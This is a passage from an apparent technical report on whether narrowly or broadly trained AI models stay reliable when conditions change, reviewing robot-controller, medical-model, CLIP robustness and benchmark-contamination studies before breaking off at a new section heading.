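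A held-out test measures only the failure rate on familiar cases. In 3,000 held-out cases, the specialist would fail about 3 times and the rival about 15 times, so a hospital that saw only these results would choose the specialist. More held-out tests would only make the hospital more confident in this choice. But p and the failure rate on unfamiliar cases often determine which system is safer, and estimating them requires separate evidence.

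A fairly small sample can be enough to estimate p. By the 3/n rule, if a hospital checks about 190 of its own recent cases and finds none that are unfamiliar, p is probably below 1.6%. This assumes that someone can recognize an unfamiliar case, which is itself a hard problem. The estimate can also go out of date. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Requests outside what the assistant is meant to handle make up 6.25% of one pool and 18.18% of the official test. If p for the invented specialist rose from 6.25% to 18.18%, its total failure rate would rise from 2.0% to 5.5% without any change to the model.

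The failure rate on unfamiliar cases is harder to estimate because cases can be unfamiliar in many ways. The NIH classifier missed nearly all the edema at Stanford but ranked X-rays from Hanoi more accurately than those from the NIH. A test at either place would have poorly predicted results at the other, and neither would show how the classifier performs after a hospital replaces its scanners.

Two kinds of narrowness have opposite effects on p in the formula. Narrow operating limits reduce it by keeping unfamiliar cases away from the system. Narrow training data tend to increase it, because they leave more cases unfamiliar, and may also raise the failure rate on those cases. A specialist system whose operating limits closely match its training data could be the safer choice, as long as people respect those limits.

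### Why theory rarely supplies the missing number

It would be useful to calculate a model's worst possible error at a new site without labelling any cases there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved the classic result of this kind in *A theory of learning from different domains*. The error rate at the new site is at most the sum of the error rate at the old site, a measure of how much the two sites' inputs differ, an allowance for estimating that difference from a limited sample, and the combined error of the single model that does best across both sites.

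To measure the difference, we can compare how often two models disagree on cases from the old place with how often they disagree on cases from the new one. The measure is the largest gap between these two rates among all pairs of models that the training method could choose from. It requires only unlabeled cases, and it ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect any of these models' answers.

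Large neural networks can learn to detect almost any difference between datasets, which makes this gap very large. One possible pair is a network that outputs "yes" for Mount Sinai X-rays and "no" for NIH ones, and a trivial model that always outputs "no". Zech and colleagues' network recognized hospitals so accurately that the two would disagree on almost every Mount Sinai X-ray and almost no NIH ones, a gap of more than 0.99. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a pneumonia detector trained at NIH being wrong about almost every X-ray at Mount Sinai. The actual detector's ranking score fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai.

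Nobody can calculate the combined error of the best model for both places without labels from the new place, so users of the theorem have to assume that it is small. The assumption is often reasonable, as when radiologists read X-rays well at both hospitals, but it fails if the correct answers have changed. For instance, the two hospitals may have different thresholds for recording pneumonia, and nobody can detect that difference from unlabeled X-rays.

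*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 bounds of this general type and marks none as fully computed in the paper that proposed it. Breitholtz and Johansson adapted four of the more promising bounds and tested them on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. At first, every bound exceeded 100% error. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. But the tests used favorable conditions: the correct answer for a given image was the same in the training setting and the new setting, and every kind of image in the new setting could also occur in the training setting. The second condition excludes kinds of images the model had no chance to learn from.

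More recent work gets the missing information from an added assumption or from labeled new cases. Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), train a second model, a critic, to agree with the first on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. They then assume that the first model's error rate rises no more between old and new cases than its rate of disagreement with the critic does, which is why the bound is only "almost" provable. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, derive a bound that still makes sense when the new cases lie outside the range of the old ones, and that can be estimated from data. However, their estimate uses labeled cases from both settings, and a hospital that has labeled cases of its own can count the model's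 errors on them instead.

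## Do broadly trained models cope better when conditions change?

To compare narrow and broad models fairly, researchers have to give both the same task and measure them before and after conditions change. The Toyota Research Institute did this with robots in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Its engineers taught two-armed robots to do tabletop jobs, from moving a kiwi to coring and slicing an apple. People first did each job by operating the robots remotely, and the controllers learned to imitate them. A controller receives camera images, the arms' positions and a written instruction. It starts with random numbers and corrects them step by step into a plan for the next 16 movements. The robot carries out the first eight, which takes less than a second, and the controller plans again.

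The broad training used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Toyota recorded about a third of them, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from public robot datasets. The team compared a generalist, fine-tuned specialists and controllers trained on a single task. All had the same network design, so size cannot explain the differences. They also all started with CLIP, an image-processing network already trained on pictures and captions from the web, so even the single-task controllers had some broad training. Controllers without any might have done worse.

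The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, generally 50 real or 200 simulated runs for each task, controller and set of conditions. In the real trials, the team alternated between controllers in random order from matching starting positions, and the evaluator did not know which one was running. To change the conditions in simulation, the team altered the lighting, the camera positions, and the colors and textures of the objects and table. On the real robots, it either moved the task to another robot station or added new objects and clutter. A person would cope easily with any of these changes, so the trials test brittleness.

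The table covers 16 simulated tasks that were part of the broad training. It shows the number of tasks on which each controller did reliably better or worse than the single-task controller.

| Controller | Conditions | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned specialist | Normal | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned specialist | Changed | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Generalist | Normal | 3 | 9 | 4 |
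| Generalist | Changed | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The statistical test allows a 5% chance of a false difference on each task, so luck could produce about one among 16 tasks. Three is not far above that, but ten is. Part of the rise from three to ten may come from the difficulty of the tasks, because 200 runs can't distinguish two controllers that both succeed nearly every time in normal conditions. Even so, testing only in normal conditions would have shown no clear difference on 12 of the 16 tasks and missed most of the benefit of broad training.

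Fine-tuned specialists were more robust than single-task controllers, but their success rates still fell on most tasks when conditions changed. One fine-tuned specialist also failed in a way that would have been hard to predict from its training. When turning a cup upside down, it succeeded in only 33.5% of normal runs, far below the other two controllers. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of those 200 runs, though it did not freeze under the changed conditions.

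The advantage extended to tasks that the broad training had left out. On three simple simulated tasks of this kind, the fine-tuned specialists were reliably better on two in normal conditions and on all three in changed ones. On five long simulated tasks, few runs succeeded under changed conditions. The fine-tuned specialist had a reliably higher success rate on only one of these tasks, but it got reliably further through four. On a real robot, the single-task controller never managed to set a breakfast table. A fine-tuned specialist trained on only 15% of the demonstrations for this task outperformed a single-task controller trained on all of them.

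### Broad training without fine-tuning

In simulation, the generalist's overall success rate was indistinguishable from that of the single-task controllers in both normal and changed conditions. On the real robots, it was reliably worse in three of eight comparisons and reliably better in none. It did worse overall in normal conditions and when the task moved to another station. The station result is surprising because the team recorded demonstrations on all nine of its stations, so the generalist had probably learned from the "new" station through other tasks.

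The team suspects that the generalist had trouble following instructions. It has to work out from a sentence which of hundreds of tasks to do, and the part of its network that processes language is small. In a side experiment, the team removed the motionless moments at the start of some demonstrations. This helped the single-task controllers, but the generalist more often began a task nobody had asked for. A single-task controller can't make this mistake, because it has only learned one task. Broad training can therefore add a way to fail even as it removes others, and assuring a generalist for one job has to include testing whether it starts the wrong task.

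A coding error that the team disclosed may also have hurt the generalist's performance. Before training, the engineers rescaled the numbers that describe each robot's movements, because different datasets record them over different ranges. During the broad training, the code rescaled some data with the settings for a different dataset. The team discovered this only after the evaluations and judged it too expensive to repeat them, so it ran a smaller check in simulation. Correcting the error there made little difference in normal conditions but improved performance in changed ones. The error affected only the broad training, so the published results probably understate how much that training helps when conditions change.

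A remaining weakness is that the comparisons treat each trained controller as fixed. The statistics account for chance variation in the test runs but not in training, although chance differences in training affected D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers. The Toyota team acknowledges this, and warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they run too few trials.

### A small controller that nearly kept up

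In *DexJoCo*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested controllers for simulated robots with fingered hands instead of simple grippers. People wearing motion-capture gloves recorded 100 demonstrations for each of 11 tasks. The researchers trained three controllers from scratch on these demonstrations and fine-tuned two large ones, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, that already had broad robot training. Each controller attempted each task 150 times.

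In six of the tasks, including hammering a nail, folding a pair of glasses and watering a plant, π0.5 succeeded in an average of 70% of attempts when the positions of the objects varied but the scene otherwise looked the same. DP-T, a lighter controller trained from scratch, succeeded in 64%, and GR00T in 56%. For a company that needs one robot to do one job in a fixed setting, π0.5's 6-point lead over DP-T may not justify using a much heavier model, and a different training run might narrow or widen the lead.

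The gap grew when the researchers also varied the camera angle, the lighting and the tabletop. The average fell to 47% for π0.5 and 46% for GR00T, but to 31% for DP-T and 37% for the best of the controllers trained from scratch. This resembles the Toyota result, except on one task. One of the controllers trained from scratch picked something up with tongs in 57% of attempts in the simpler scenes, against 24% for π0.5 and 13% for GR00T, and it kept its lead when the scenes varied more.

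However, Wang and colleagues trained the controllers separately for each setting, so a controller tested under varied lighting had also learned from demonstrations with varied lighting. Both results therefore come from what this report calls held-out tests, and neither measures a distribution shift. They suggest that broad training helps a controller learn a varied task from 100 demonstrations. A controller given demonstrations only from the simpler scenes might do much worse in the varied ones, regardless of its earlier training.

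### Medical images

In medicine, a model called a "specialist" is usually a fine-tuned specialist. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models that process images and text together, using 12 public medical datasets. The researchers work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, and public research councils in Canada and Hong Kong funded the study. They matched medical models with general ones from the same family. MedGemma, for example, is a version of Gemma 3 with further training on medical images and text. Some of the other medical models are closer to specialist models, because their developers retrained the network largely on medical images and captions.

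Without further training, the medical models answered questions about images better than their general counterparts, by about 7 percentage points on average. In diagnosis, their average lead in ranking score was only 0.04, which could be due to chance. The medical models tended to do best on the kinds of image their training had covered, but even there they did not beat the general models on every dataset.

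The researchers then trained the general models a little on each dataset, by fitting a simple classifier on top of the network or adjusting a small part of it. The general models now beat the unadapted medical models by 0.18 in diagnosis and by 9 points in question answering. This result can help a hospital decide whether to use a medical model without adapting it or adapt a general one. It is poor evidence about narrow training, because only the general models had been trained on data like the hospital's.

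In a more even comparison, both kinds of model got the same extra training on image types that were rare or absent in the medical models' earlier training, such as laser scans of the retina. The general models scored 0.05 higher in diagnosis, which could still be chance, and 6 points higher in question answering, which was barely statistically significant. Zhong and colleagues suggest that medical training may limit how well a model transfers to unfamiliar images.

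But each model trained on examples from the same dataset before the test, so this comparison tests how well a model learns a new type of image. It is weaker evidence of how a model handles a type of image it has not trained on. The study's results for that situation are mixed. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, did well at answering questions about the laser scans although its training had not covered them. Only the strongest medical model beat the general ones at diagnosing disease from the same scans. A medical model might therefore cope with an unfamiliar scan in one task and fail in another.

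Some of the comparisons are also small or uneven. On PAPILA, a collection of retina photographs, the general model BLIP-2 had a ranking score of 0.867 after extra training, against 0.813 for the best medical model. But the PAPILA test has only 56 images, and BLIP-2 has about 1.2 billion parameters, more than any of the medical models it was compared with on diagnosis. The study grouped images only by type, so it can't show how the models would handle a new scanner or another hospital's patients, which is where the pneumonia detectors in Zech and colleagues' study went wrong.

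### Twenty wounds

*Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on previously unseen photographs of 20 patients' wounds. Computer scientists at the New Jersey Institute of Technology ran the study with surgeons at Robert Wood Johnson Hospital, and their paper names no funder. Each model answered 12 questions about each wound, such as whether it was infected and which dressing to use, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a panel of wound-care experts.

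The general chatbots did best, with ChatGPT right on 72.5% of the 240 answers and Claude on 62.1%. The best medical model, HuluMed, got 40%. Gemma 3 got 33.8%, more than either of the two MedGemma models its developers built from it, which scored 25.8% (the smaller) and 17.5% (the larger). On its face, medical training made a general model worse at medicine.

The scoring casts doubt on that reading. The researchers marked any hedged answer as wrong, even if it pointed to the right treatment. Five of the questions ask for a yes or no, and two offer three choices. Someone who guessed on those seven and got the other five wrong would average about 26%, which is more than the larger MedGemma scored. Xue and colleagues report that it often failed to answer directly, which probably lost it many points. That failure matters if a nurse needs a clear instruction, but it tells us little about whether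 the model recognized the wound. With only 20 wounds, the 8-point gap between Gemma 3 and the smaller MedGemma could also be due to chance, although the gaps between the chatbots and the medical models are too large for that.

*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, written by MedGemma's developers, is much more favorable to the model. It reports that MedGemma beat substantially larger general models on medical image tasks and did only slightly worse than Gemma models of the same size on general tests. The smaller MedGemma cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. The developers have an interest in the result, but their tests covered a much wider range of tasks than the wound study, which used 20 wounds. If both studies are right, MedGemma does well on the kinds of image and question that its training emphasized and badly on a job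 that differs from them. That would mean the fine-tuned specialist is brittle, but the wound study's marking scheme makes it impossible to be sure.

### Questions from doctors

For medical text, whether specialist training appears to help depends largely on whether researchers compare a fine-tuned model with the general model it came from or with the best general model available. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical versions beat their own base models on most of its health datasets. *BRIDGE* (2025) ranked 95 models on text from clinical practice and found no general advantage for the medical ones. The medical model with the highest average across specialties, a version of MedGemma, came 14th. It beat several larger general models, so medical training may provide a benefit that is too small to close the gap with the strongest general models.

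Broadly trained models had a smaller head start a few years ago. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that specialized clinical models with only 345 million parameters easily beat much larger general models that were given examples in the prompt but no further training. The small models were trained narrowly in both stages, first on clinical notes and then on examples of one task.

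A dispute in 2026 concerned OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions and cites its sources. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, three of the leading general models of June 2026. In the study, 149 American physicians judged pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The physicians specialized in the topic of each question and were not shown the names of the systems. They preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on accuracy and by 39 on the quality of its sources.

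The researchers, who include statisticians and physicians from the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard and Stanford, are not affiliated with OpenEvidence. But the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and just over 1% completed the evaluation. Those with OpenEvidence accounts favored it on accuracy by 34 points and those without by 23, so familiarity may explain some of the lead but not all of it. One of the researchers analyzed the ratings without knowing which system was which, and the team published the questions, answers and ratings.

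A study from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had reached the opposite conclusion. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026, four days before OpenEvidence began emailing physicians. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both OpenEvidence and a rival tool from UpToDate. The team first used 500 questions from two public benchmarks, and a panel of AI models marked the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had trained on the benchmark answers, so the team added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Three physicians from a group of 12 marked each answer without knowing where it came from.

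OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said it had refused an earlier request from members of the NYU team for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the team should have disclosed this. Oermann said the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required and stood by the results. The team had first submitted the paper in December 2025. Both studies involve someone with a possible stake in the outcome, but OpenEvidence's role in the favorable study is documented, while the accusation against the NYU team is disputed.

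The source of the questions probably explains part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues note that the NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while their own came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may take different problems to each tool. Adam Rodman, a physician who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up facts such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each study tested the systems on the questions that one kind of system usually gets, and that kind did better.

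This can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench, a public set of health questions, and got opposite results. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence's accuracy lead on those questions was smaller, at 14 points, but still reliable. The NYU team's use of AI markers doesn't obviously explain the reversal either, because when Feng and colleagues asked the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers, the models also generally put OpenEvidence first. The NYU team had its markers score each answer separately against fixed criteria, while Feng and colleagues had their markers choose between two answers. The two studies also used different versions of some general models.

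The bigger difficulty is that OpenEvidence may not be narrowly trained. Spichak describes it as a language model trained on medical literature. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to "targeted engineering and customization", which could mean medical training, retrieval (software that searches medical journals and gives the model relevant documents along with the question), or both. If it relies on retrieval alone, the underlying model could be a general one. The general models in this test could search the web, but they received little guidance beyond the question. OpenEvidence's win shows that a company can build a better product for one group of users, but not how much the model's own training contributed.

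### Size, data and computing power

The strongest evidence favors models that are trained broadly and then fine-tuned for a task over models trained only on that task. Toyota's fine-tuned controllers did at least as well as single-task controllers on nearly every task, and their advantage was clearer when conditions changed. Broad training without fine-tuning has a weaker record in robotics than in medicine, where general chatbots have beaten several medical models. However, those chatbots follow instructions far better than Toyota's generalist and are far larger than most of the medical models they beat. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* notes that its medical and general models differed in design, scale of training and overall ability, so the general models' success did not show that medical training is ineffective.

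Toyota controlled for size but not for computing power. The broad training ran for 48,000 steps of 2,560 examples each, or about 123 million examples, counting repeats. A single-task controller for a simulated task trained on 8 million. A fine-tuned specialist trained on another 3 million after the broad training, so it had about 16 times as much training in total. Toyota can reuse the broad training for hundreds of tasks, so building many controllers this way may still take less computing. But a single-task controller given as much training might have closed some of the gap, or might have just memorized its demonstrations.

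The amount of data is harder to separate from its variety. The Toyota team repeated the broad training on a quarter, half and all of its own tasks, and then on all of them plus the public datasets. When the models were fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations for a new task, each increase reliably improved the result, but each increase added both tasks and hours. To find out which mattered, the team would have to compare 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations with 1,700 hours of a single task, recorded under many kinds of lighting and with many different objects. None of these studies tested a controller trained in that second way, on a narrow task but a broad range of conditions.

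## Does broad training teach a model to generalize, or only show it more cases?

Toyota's fine-tuned robot controllers handled changed conditions better than its single-task ones, but the experiment can't show why. Broad training might help through generalization, by teaching a model features that still work in conditions absent from its training data. For example, a model that recognizes dogs by their shape could also recognize a drawing of a dog. Or it might help through coverage, because the training data already include the conditions that testers consider new. Toyota's broad training was so varied that it may have included camera positions like the new ones used in testing, for instance.

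In the formula for the total failure rate, coverage lowers p, the share of unfamiliar cases, and generalization lowers the failure rate on those cases. Developers can check coverage by searching the training data, but they can measure generalization only on unfamiliar cases.

### CLIP and effective robustness

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, the image model that Toyota's controllers started from. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a written label for each category and picks the closest match. Most earlier classifiers had learned from the photographs in ImageNet. Researchers had built seven other test sets that show the same kinds of object differently, such as in drawings, at odd angles or in video frames. On these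 sets, a standard ImageNet-trained network made five times as many mistakes as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%.

Such gaps are hard to compare, because a model that does better on ordinary images usually does better on altered ones too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models and found that ordinary accuracy predicted altered accuracy very well. They therefore defined:

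effective robustness = accuracy on the altered test − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test

The prediction comes from a line fitted to standard ImageNet models. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the altered one, where the line predicts 68%. Its effective robustness is +7 points. A second model scores 90% and 76%, but the line predicts 79% on the altered test, so its effective robustness is −3 points even though its altered accuracy is higher than the first model's.

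Of the methods Taori and colleagues examined, only training on more varied data gave effective robustness on several natural test sets. The gains were small, about 1 to 2 points for the best models, and a large dataset didn't guarantee them. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

CLIP's advantage was much larger, and its captions do not seem to explain it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. The web images are therefore the likely cause, though it is unclear which of their properties is responsible.

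OpenAI's researchers suspected that broad training helped their image model, CLIP, by covering more cases rather than by teaching it to generalize. CLIP correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test, and a very simple classifier trained on the digits' raw pixels did better. When the researchers searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no images like the MNIST digits. They wrote that CLIP does little to address the underlying brittleness of deep learning, and that it is "a naive assumption" to expect varied data to make everything familiar.

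CLIP's robustness also depended on the classifier applied to its features. When the team fitted a new classifier to the same features using ImageNet's training photographs, ordinary accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the altered sets fell slightly and the effective robustness almost disappeared.

### Removing the drawings from the training data

If CLIP succeeds because of coverage, removing the familiar images from its training data should make it fail. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For every picture in a test set of sketches, they deleted any training image that resembled it more closely than ImageNet's training photographs do. Removing these 8.3 million images, out of about 200 million, lowered accuracy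 on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The fitted line predicts about 14% for an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary images, so CLIP kept an advantage of about 30 points.

That result is weaker evidence of generalization than it looks, because the filter worked picture by picture. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of many other things. The researchers said they had no reliable way to recognize sketches, so they did not remove them as a category.

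The same five researchers and two colleagues then built one in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A rendition is a sketch, painting or graphic with flat or simplified textures. The researchers used 13,000 of the labels to train classifiers to sort the whole collection, and set the cutoffs so that 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. These strict cutoffs left almost two-thirds of the collection unsorted but yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Using the classifiers, they also found that at least 6.4% of the training data left after the 2023 filtering were renditions.

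The team trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. It also cleaned the test sets, because some collections of drawings contained photographs.

| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
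| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained only on natural images recognized fewer than half as many renditions as the model trained on the random sample. On most rendition test sets, its accuracy stayed at around 0.4 times that of a model trained on an equally large random sample, even as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Replacing less than a quarter of its training images with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions and lowered its accuracy on natural images by less than a point.

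Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data creates an "illusion" of generalization. But their results show that CLIP did learn something about drawings from photographs, although much less efficiently than from drawings. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance when there are hundreds of categories, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The natural-only model also kept CLIP's effective robustness on unusual photographs, such as objects at odd angles, but its 57 million web photographs probably included many like these.

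### Learning about sketches from clip art

Removing every rendition also removed most of the variety in style, so the experiment can't show whether a model could learn about sketches from paintings and clip art. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training CLIP models on photographs plus chosen sets of other styles, with similar total amounts of data. They then tested how well each model identified sketches of the same group of objects.

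| Training data added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects that were wrong answers in the test | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that included the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on the other styles closed about two-fifths of the performance gap between a model that had seen only photographs and one that had seen sketches of the tested objects. This is generalization in a fairly strict sense, because the training set contained no collection of sketches. Kempf and colleagues found that a model generalized well when it processed different styles with many of the same internal features. Some weather models seem to do something similar when they apply patterns from one region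 to another. But on Quickdraw, a collection of rough doodles, the image models failed no matter how many other styles they had seen.

Adding some sketches to the training data lowered the model's accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If the training sketches show only certain objects, a model can learn that sketches always show those objects. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when they used sketches of objects that were not among the test's answer choices, which supports this explanation. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detectors used a similar shortcut.

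These results also make coverage and generalization hard to separate, because the amount of generalization a condition requires depends on how unfamiliar it is. A sketch is less unfamiliar to a model trained on clip art than to one trained only on photographs, and Kempf and colleagues found that some styles helped much more than others.

### Distortions that the web does not contain

Researchers can also leave the training data unchanged and test models on invented distortions that web collections are unlikely to include. An older test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and compression marks to photographs. These distortions were new to models trained on ImageNet, but the web is full of blurry and badly compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture from small pictures used as tiles, and another breaks it into bent vertical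 lines.

On this test, models did much worse on average than on ImageNet-C, and their scores varied more. This fits the view that coverage had inflated the ImageNet-C scores. However, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. If the distortions really were new, coverage can't explain that result. Those models also weren't brittle on this test, since people found the images at least as hard.

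The evidence that the distortions were new to the models is indirect. Li and colleagues cite the low scores, among other signs, but a model can also score low on a familiar test if it is hard. Performance on artificial distortions may also be a poor guide to performance in ordinary use, because Taori and colleagues found that it predicted robustness to natural changes weakly at best.

### A threshold in a simple problem

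*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem where it is easy to measure how far a test lies from the training data, which nobody can do exactly with images. In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a new task from examples in its input, without further training. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied each of ten input numbers by its own weight and added up the results. A small transformer saw up to 50 inputs, with the answers to the earlier ones, and had to predict the next answer.

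The ten weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space, so the angle between two directions measures how different two tasks are. The team trained each model only on directions within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, then tested it on all directions. When the chosen angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well inside the training range and worse outside it. Above that, they did about equally well everywhere.

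The switch shows that a transformer can learn a general method from incomplete data, but this happened only when training covered most of the possible tasks. In ten dimensions, directions within 120 degrees of a fixed one make up about 94% of all directions. In three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, they make up 75%. The models did generalize to the remaining directions, which lay up to 60 degrees from anything in training.

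Goddard and colleagues partly separated the effect of the amount of data from that of its variety, which the robot studies could not do. They trained 480 models, varying both the angle over which the training tasks were spread and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks, spread over a wide range, failed even on new tasks within that range. Models trained on many similar tasks handled new ones inside their range but not outside it. Only models trained on many varied tasks did well both inside and outside their range. The threshold for variety was the same with two layers as with ten, so a bigger network did not make up for a lack of variety.

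Narrow training still had an advantage when examples were few. Specialized models beat least squares, the standard general-purpose method, on tasks within the range they were trained on, because training had biased them toward answers in that range.

The 120-degree threshold does not apply directly to X-rays or language, where there is no agreed way to measure the angle between two tasks. Even in these simple problems, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees when the answers were noisy and fell to about 60 degrees in one nonlinear version. Goddard and colleagues also cite work in which transformers largely failed when the relation between inputs and answers changed, despite varied training. That relation would change between two hospitals with different criteria for recording pneumonia.

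### When coverage is enough

Coverage helps a hospital as much as generalization does, provided the training data includes the conditions the hospital will meet. If a model reads portable X-rays correctly, patients benefit equally whether it generalized from other X-rays or learned from thousands of portable ones. Coverage is also easier to plan, because developers can list the expected conditions and collect data for each. It doesn't require a general model, since a company that builds only X-ray classifiers can gather images from many hospitals and scanners, as long as it checks that the added images don't introduce new shortcuts.

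A guarantee of accuracy can depend heavily on which tasks the training covered. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves that a transformer trained on a mixture of prediction tasks can remain accurate when the mixture changes. One part of the error bound grows with √(χ² + 1), where χ² measures how much the mixture in use differs from the training mixture. If the model is used only on a kind of task that made up 1% of the training mixture, this factor is √100, or 10, and enough additional training can compensate for it. If the training mixture included none of that kind of task, the factor is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

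Azizian and Hasan (2026) found in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that including more extreme tasks in training helps a model identify the right task after a shift, but makes it generalize less well when training data are limited. A developer with only a few thousand X-rays may therefore have to cover common cases less well in order to include rare ones.

### Tests that are less new than they look

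Coverage becomes a problem for assurance when testers don't know about it. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination, where the training data contain copies of test examples, from domain-level contamination, where training and test examples come from roughly the same distribution. Testers who don't know about domain-level contamination may mistake a held-out test for a test of new conditions.

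OpenAI's team looked for copies of CLIP's test images in its training data and found that the copies rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But the search could not show how much CLIP's performance depended on the millions of other drawings on the web.

Language models have a similar problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded test problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

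Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one it had not seen, but not on a related benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark throughout. Still, a developer who saw only the MuSR scores could have concluded that the model had improved at reasoning in general. The MBPP finding is less troubling for ordinary use. One exercise asks for a program to flatten a nested list, and a user who needs that program gets it whether or not the model has seen the problem before.

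Many evaluations don't check whether the test data was in the model's training data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models that make predictions from tables. All five relied on public datasets that were almost certainly in the training data, and none looked for contamination. Outsiders may also struggle to detect contamination afterwards. In *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026), a detector that looks for suspiciously uniform outputs did no better than chance on small models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated. Methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to the test text did better, but many users of commercial models can't see those probabilities.

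Narrow training makes it easier to tell whether a model has already seen the test data. All of the NIH classifier's medical training images came from one hospital, so its testers knew it hadn't learned from Stanford's X-rays. If a general model's developer keeps the training data secret, a hospital can't be sure that any public collection of X-rays is new to the model.

The hospital can avoid part of the problem by testing the model on a random sample of its own recent cases, which measures performance on such cases whether the model generalizes or has only seen similar ones in training. But the result won't show how well the model would do with a new type of scanner, since its success on the old scanners could come from having trained on similar images. Testing on images made after training ended ensures that the model hasn't seen those exact images, but it may still have seen similar ones.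 Artificial distortions like those in LAION-C are more likely to be new to the model, but they are less like anything a hospital will see.

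## How do highly accurate specialist systems fail in rare conditions?

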